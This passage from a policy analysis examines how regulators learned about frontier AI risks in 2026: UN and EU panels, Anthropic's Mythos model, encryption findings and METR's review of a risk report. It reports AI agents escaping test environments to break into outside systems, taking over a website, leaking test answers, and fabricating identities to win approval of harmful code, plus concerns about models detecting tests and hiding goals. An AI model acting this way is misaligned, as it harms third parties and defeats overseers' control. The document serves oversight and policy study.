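The best evidence so far is that the reports get officials' attention. Singapore's digital minister and the director of the UK AI Security Institute discussed the Safety Report at the February session with Bengio. The UN panel's preliminary report was the official starting point for the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. Bengio also attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI two days after the panel released its September brief.

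The panel published the report only five days before the Dialogue, so delegates had little time to study it. The executive summary is available in the UN's six official languages, but the full text is available only in English and French, so an official who reads neither would have had the findings without most of the evidence.

Rules, regulatory guidance and parliamentary papers that rely on the UN panel's report are hard to find. This isn't surprising after five months, since a regulator may need longer than that to draft and consult on a rule. But nobody can yet credit the panel with instrumental use, where research shapes a particular decision. The EU panel's October meeting came 18 days after the UN brief on a similar subject, but the incidents themselves would have been enough reason to call the meeting.

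Conceptual use is more likely, although it would be harder to trace. The UN panel's brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A regulator could adopt that definition without mentioning the panel. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and that policies based on that definition will make those people harder to hold responsible. The danger seems smaller for laws like the AI Act, which place duties on named companies however a scientific report defines AI.

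A researcher could look for both kinds of use by comparing drafts of a rule from before and after a report's publication. New definitions, or new questions to developers about whether a model can tell when it is being tested, would be better evidence than a footnote citing the report. The researcher would also have to check whether the regulator's own staff had already been working on the same change.

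### Do AI risk experts form an epistemic community?

Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires shared values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. AI risk experts as a group don't meet it. The UN panel's September brief states that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others dismiss this as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

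The dispute over the Hugging Face incident is partly about causes, not just about how likely a disaster is. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its press release on the brief, the UN panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. But it is more worried that agents may pick up their own goals from the way developers now train them, and then deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done.

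Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject this interpretation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do. The company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. They would rely mainly on making companies liable for the damage. The brief also discusses liability, but warns that it may be hard to prove what caused the harm, define reasonable care, or make one firm pay for an enormous loss.

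A regulator's questions to a developer would depend on which account it believed. If it blamed training, it would need to know how the developer rewards its models and checks them for hidden goals, whereas a security audit might be enough if it blamed careless engineering. It could require both the information and the audit, but a regulator with three technical staff would have to choose where to begin.

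The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. The brief uses agents' written reasoning to describe what they were doing, and at one point compares it to motivated reasoning in people. Tucker and colleagues answer that such text shows only which output was plausible given the training data and context, and can't reveal intentions. The UN panel's own July report had called such evidence promising, but only if the written reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. An official can't settle this question by reading the transcripts.

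A narrower group, the researchers who test frontier models for dangerous abilities and study loss of control, comes much closer to Haas's definition. Most of them fear catastrophe and believe that training can produce goals nobody intended. They trust experiments that put models under pressure, and many want independent tests before release. They also work together closely. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the EU panel, co-wrote a study that the UN panel cites as evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested.

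They have also begun to take official posts, as Haas expected. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Alessandro Abate, who is listed as a member of the EU panel, is now the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Any influence this group has may come more from such appointments than from published reports. Showing this would require tracing members' contacts with officials and finding decisions that would otherwise have gone differently.

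The UN panel fits the definition of an epistemic community poorly, because the General Assembly chose its members for their variety. They include specialists in children's rights, languages and robotics as well as AI safety. Such a group may find it harder than a close-knit one to press for a policy, but its agreement gives a regulator stronger evidence, since its members are less likely to have started from the same assumptions. Tucker and colleagues, who criticize the panel, say it "rightly warns" that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems.

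## Case reports: how regulators learned about particular AI models in 2026

A scientific panel can explain the dangers of AI in general, but in 2026 regulators also needed facts about particular models, sometimes within days. They learned most of those facts from company disclosures. The public record is detailed enough to trace three episodes: the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, the escape of AI agents from test environments, and the discovery of weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

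### Mythos and the financial authorities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and reported that the model had found thousands of severe security flaws across all major operating systems and browsers. Only about 40 organisations got access, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before criminals had anything similar.

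RTÉ reported that the US Treasury hosted a meeting about Mythos with the heads of several large banks that same Tuesday. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the meeting at short notice. The timing suggests that the Treasury knew about the model before the public did, but nobody has published what it knew or who told it.

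Other countries' authorities soon tried to catch up. By 12 April the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the UK Treasury were in talks with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic's latest AI model* (2026). The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* adds that the Bank of Canada had already held an emergency session. Until around Anthropic's announcement, most policymakers had expected that month's IMF and World Bank meetings in Washington to focus on the conflict in the Middle East, but concern about Mythos dominated them, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

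Very few of these authorities could check Anthropic's public claims. The clearest exception was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had early access to Mythos. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI had run the same cyber tests on models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports AISI's finding that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

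In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could easily be chance. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

AISI's tests were valuable partly because Anthropic's warning also served the company's interests. A developer that calls its model too dangerous for general release is advertising how powerful the model is. In Crawford and Sobel's model of interested advice, a regulator learns most when a company admits something it would rather deny, and Anthropic's warning was only partly such an admission. AISI was not selling Mythos, and its results supported the claim that the model was a real advance.

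The table shows what various public bodies had to go on between April and the middle of the year.

| Public body | Known basis for its view of Mythos |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Early access and its own tests |
| Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury | Talks with the NCSC and major banks; AISI's published results |
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Not public |
| Bank of Canada | Not public |
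| Members of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together G20 financial regulators | A briefing that Anthropic agreed to give, reported in May |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | An offer of access |
| Several European finance officials | Requests to American colleagues for information |
| Reserve Bank of India | Talks with foreign regulators, Indian banks and government officials |

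The entry on European officials comes from PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*, and the one on India from Retail Banker International. Authorities, especially those in Washington, may have had better information than they made public. The offer to ENISA doesn't show that anyone there tested the model.

Some banks were better informed than their supervisors. Anthropic named only JPMorgan Chase as a bank with access, but Retail Banker International reported that Bank of America had also been testing Mythos from the start. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that all institutions should be able to use the model, partly to keep competition fair. A supervisor without access could have asked a bank with access what it had found. The bank would have had little reason to flatter Anthropic, although it might not have wanted to describe its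 own weaknesses.

European institutions depended on the developers' goodwill. According to the privacy association IAPP, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once the office's enforcement powers began in August.

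### The UK joint statement of 15 May

The Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury published their joint statement 38 days after Anthropic's announcement. In the text on the FCA website, they judge that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber security, and work faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They tell financial firms to find and repair flaws more quickly, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, and consider using automated defences. They also say boards should understand the risks well enough to set a strategy and pay to replace or protect old systems.

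The authorities did not name Mythos or cite a test. According to a footnote, the statement brings together existing messages and is not meant to introduce new expectations. It refers firms to the NCSC and to a joint resilience group of the authorities and the industry for technical advice. That group had held a webinar on frontier AI the day before.

This was a sensible division of labour for bank supervisors, who can ask how long a bank takes to fix a serious flaw without knowing how Mythos finds one. But the statement gives no deadline or target, so a bank that thought it already fixed flaws quickly enough could carry on as before.

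It is unclear how much AISI's work influenced the authorities. AISI published its second set of results two days before the statement, which suggests some influence, but the NCSC, the banks or the general alarm in Washington could have led to the same text. The statement is better evidence of a change in how the authorities thought about cyber risk than of a change in their rules caused by a particular finding.

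### The Commission's questions about escaped agents

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to know that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Reuters reported that both companies had briefed the European Commission by 31 July (Foo, 2026), two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged in its own report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

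Another incident became public in early September. Thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website for programmers and left about 18,000 messages there, some of which shared answers to test questions. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports that the EU was "looking into" the incident by 7 September. It isn't known whether OpenAI had told the Commission beforehand.

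The Commission judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered enough documentation about the summer break-ins. By 14 October the AI Office had sent them formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Office also asked for more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

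In early December, more than four months after the first briefings, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal investigations that month or in January. The British response to Mythos was much faster, but the British authorities could publish general advice without proving anything about Anthropic, whereas the Commission may have to defend a fine in court. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from the Commission's small technical staff and how much from legal caution.

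The law may turn out to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of expertise. The AI Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. In Stanciuc's account, people familiar with the case said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, while legal experts doubted this because both happened during tests. If the experts are right, the Commission could understand what went wrong and still be unable to punish it. This would be a serious gap, because dangerous behaviour is most likely to appear first in tests.

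A public body can also find such behaviour itself. AISI gave agents a fictional cyber security task 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Some of the agents directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent made up online identities to persuade someone to approve harmful code.

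An Anthropic agent took 17 of the 19 actions and an OpenAI agent took two. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's agent is more dangerous, because several actions can come from a single run. AISI had its own record of what the agents did, so it didn't need to ask either company for a summary. It also lost control of agents in its own tests, which is a reason for regulators to invest in secure facilities before they do their own testing. AISI still relies on the companies for access, which they give voluntarily.

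### The encryption disclosures

Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which it designed to withstand future quantum computers.

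The companies had told the government long before they told the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks going back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

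The NSA was unusually well prepared to receive such a disclosure. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models, and tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters. The subject also helped, because a skilled cryptographer can check a mathematical argument without access to the model that produced it, which isn't possible for a claim that a model is safe.

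A second government has offered some confirmation. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His remarks don't establish whether the NCSC checked the mathematics itself or accepted the NSA's conclusion.

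The government responded publicly on 2 December, when three US agencies wrote in a joint statement on the NSA website that, "in consultation with these technology companies", they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to list where they use vulnerable types of encryption and move to post-quantum standards faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The disclosures probably made the transition more urgent, but the president had already ordered that it be sped up in June.

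The companies therefore found the problem, helped the government assess its severity and discussed with officials what to disclose and when. Both had an interest in the outcome because, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to reassure investors as well as governments. With a less expert agency, this arrangement would carry a high risk of information capture. The NSA could have disagreed with the companies on technical grounds, although it has secrets and interests of its own.

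Regulators outside this small circle had little information. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on the day of the warning that it wasn't clear whether the agencies were referring to that research. The NCSC confirmed the next day that they weren't.

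People with partial information then added to the confusion. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told the public to assume that two of the most widely used types of encryption were affected. Others tried to work out the secret from the wording of the NSA's guidance (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and that even security experts struggled to judge the threat. The companies' statement on 5 December was partly meant to calm the alarm, but neither they nor the government had identified the affected standards (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*).

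A bank supervisor could still use the NSA's advice and ask banks to list their encryption and plan its replacement, without knowing which weakness the models found. But without knowing how serious the weakness was, the supervisor couldn't judge how much money or disruption replacing it sooner was worth.

Secrecy may have been right here, since publishing the methods would have helped attackers. In July Anthropic had been able to publish two other cryptographic findings in detail, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because they affected no system in use. This pattern is uncomfortable for regulators, because the findings that outsiders have to take on trust are the dangerous ones.

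### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

An outside evaluator who sees the confidential material can partly solve this problem. In August Anthropic published a risk report concluding that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. On 20 October the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

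METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If a model is harmless because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, its low rating gives a regulator little assurance that the next model will be harmless too. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

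The public version of the risk report also left out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who read only the public version would therefore probably have overestimated how good the monitoring was. This is one of the few documented cases in which someone could compare a developer's public account with a fuller one and report which was more favorable.

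Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. The company did disclose some embarrassing facts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. METR's readers know that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse, but they can't judge how much worse.

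METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of the report and other materials. METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. The report had two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public one to match the later text (METR, 2026). In May, METR expected changes to another Anthropic report it had reviewed. A regulator who downloaded either report only once could have relied on an outdated version.

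METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens by stating that the companies redacted no information important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. A regulator with no technical staff could ask every developer for a similar independent statement to learn whether the redacted material matters.

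METR can't replace a regulator, because it depends on companies choosing to share their files and can't compel them to act on its criticism. The AI Office can demand documents, and its October requests covered external evaluation, among other subjects. It could ask Anthropic for the unredacted risk report and compare it with METR's review, but there is no public sign of whether it has.

### How far a few partly secret cases can be trusted

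One well-documented case is enough to disprove a general claim. AISI's results show that a government body, not only a company, can test frontier models well enough to learn things for itself. The AI Office's formal requests show that voluntary disclosure doesn't always give a regulator what it thinks it needs.

We can't tell from these cases how often companies disclose what they know. Most are public because a company or an agency chose to talk, and an incident that a developer kept quiet would be missing. Some of the government's work is missing too. VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but gives no names, reasons or dates. If this is accurate, the NSA may have stopped dangerous releases that nobody will hear about, or blocked safe ones by mistake.

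The basic measure of a disclosure channel is the time between a company's discovery and its report to a regulator. For the encryption weaknesses, that time is not publicly known, because the companies wrote that they reported them "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of discovery. For Mythos, the public can count the days only from the announcement, not from when Anthropic first recognised what the model could do.

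Regulators could fill this gap without revealing technical secrets. For each serious disclosure, they could record when the company first knew of the problem, when it told them, which documents it attached, who checked the claim and what the regulator did next. They could publish these records once the danger had passed. After a few dozen entries, researchers could start to compare companies that reported voluntarily with those legally required to report, and see whether regulators with their own testers found problems that other regulators missed.
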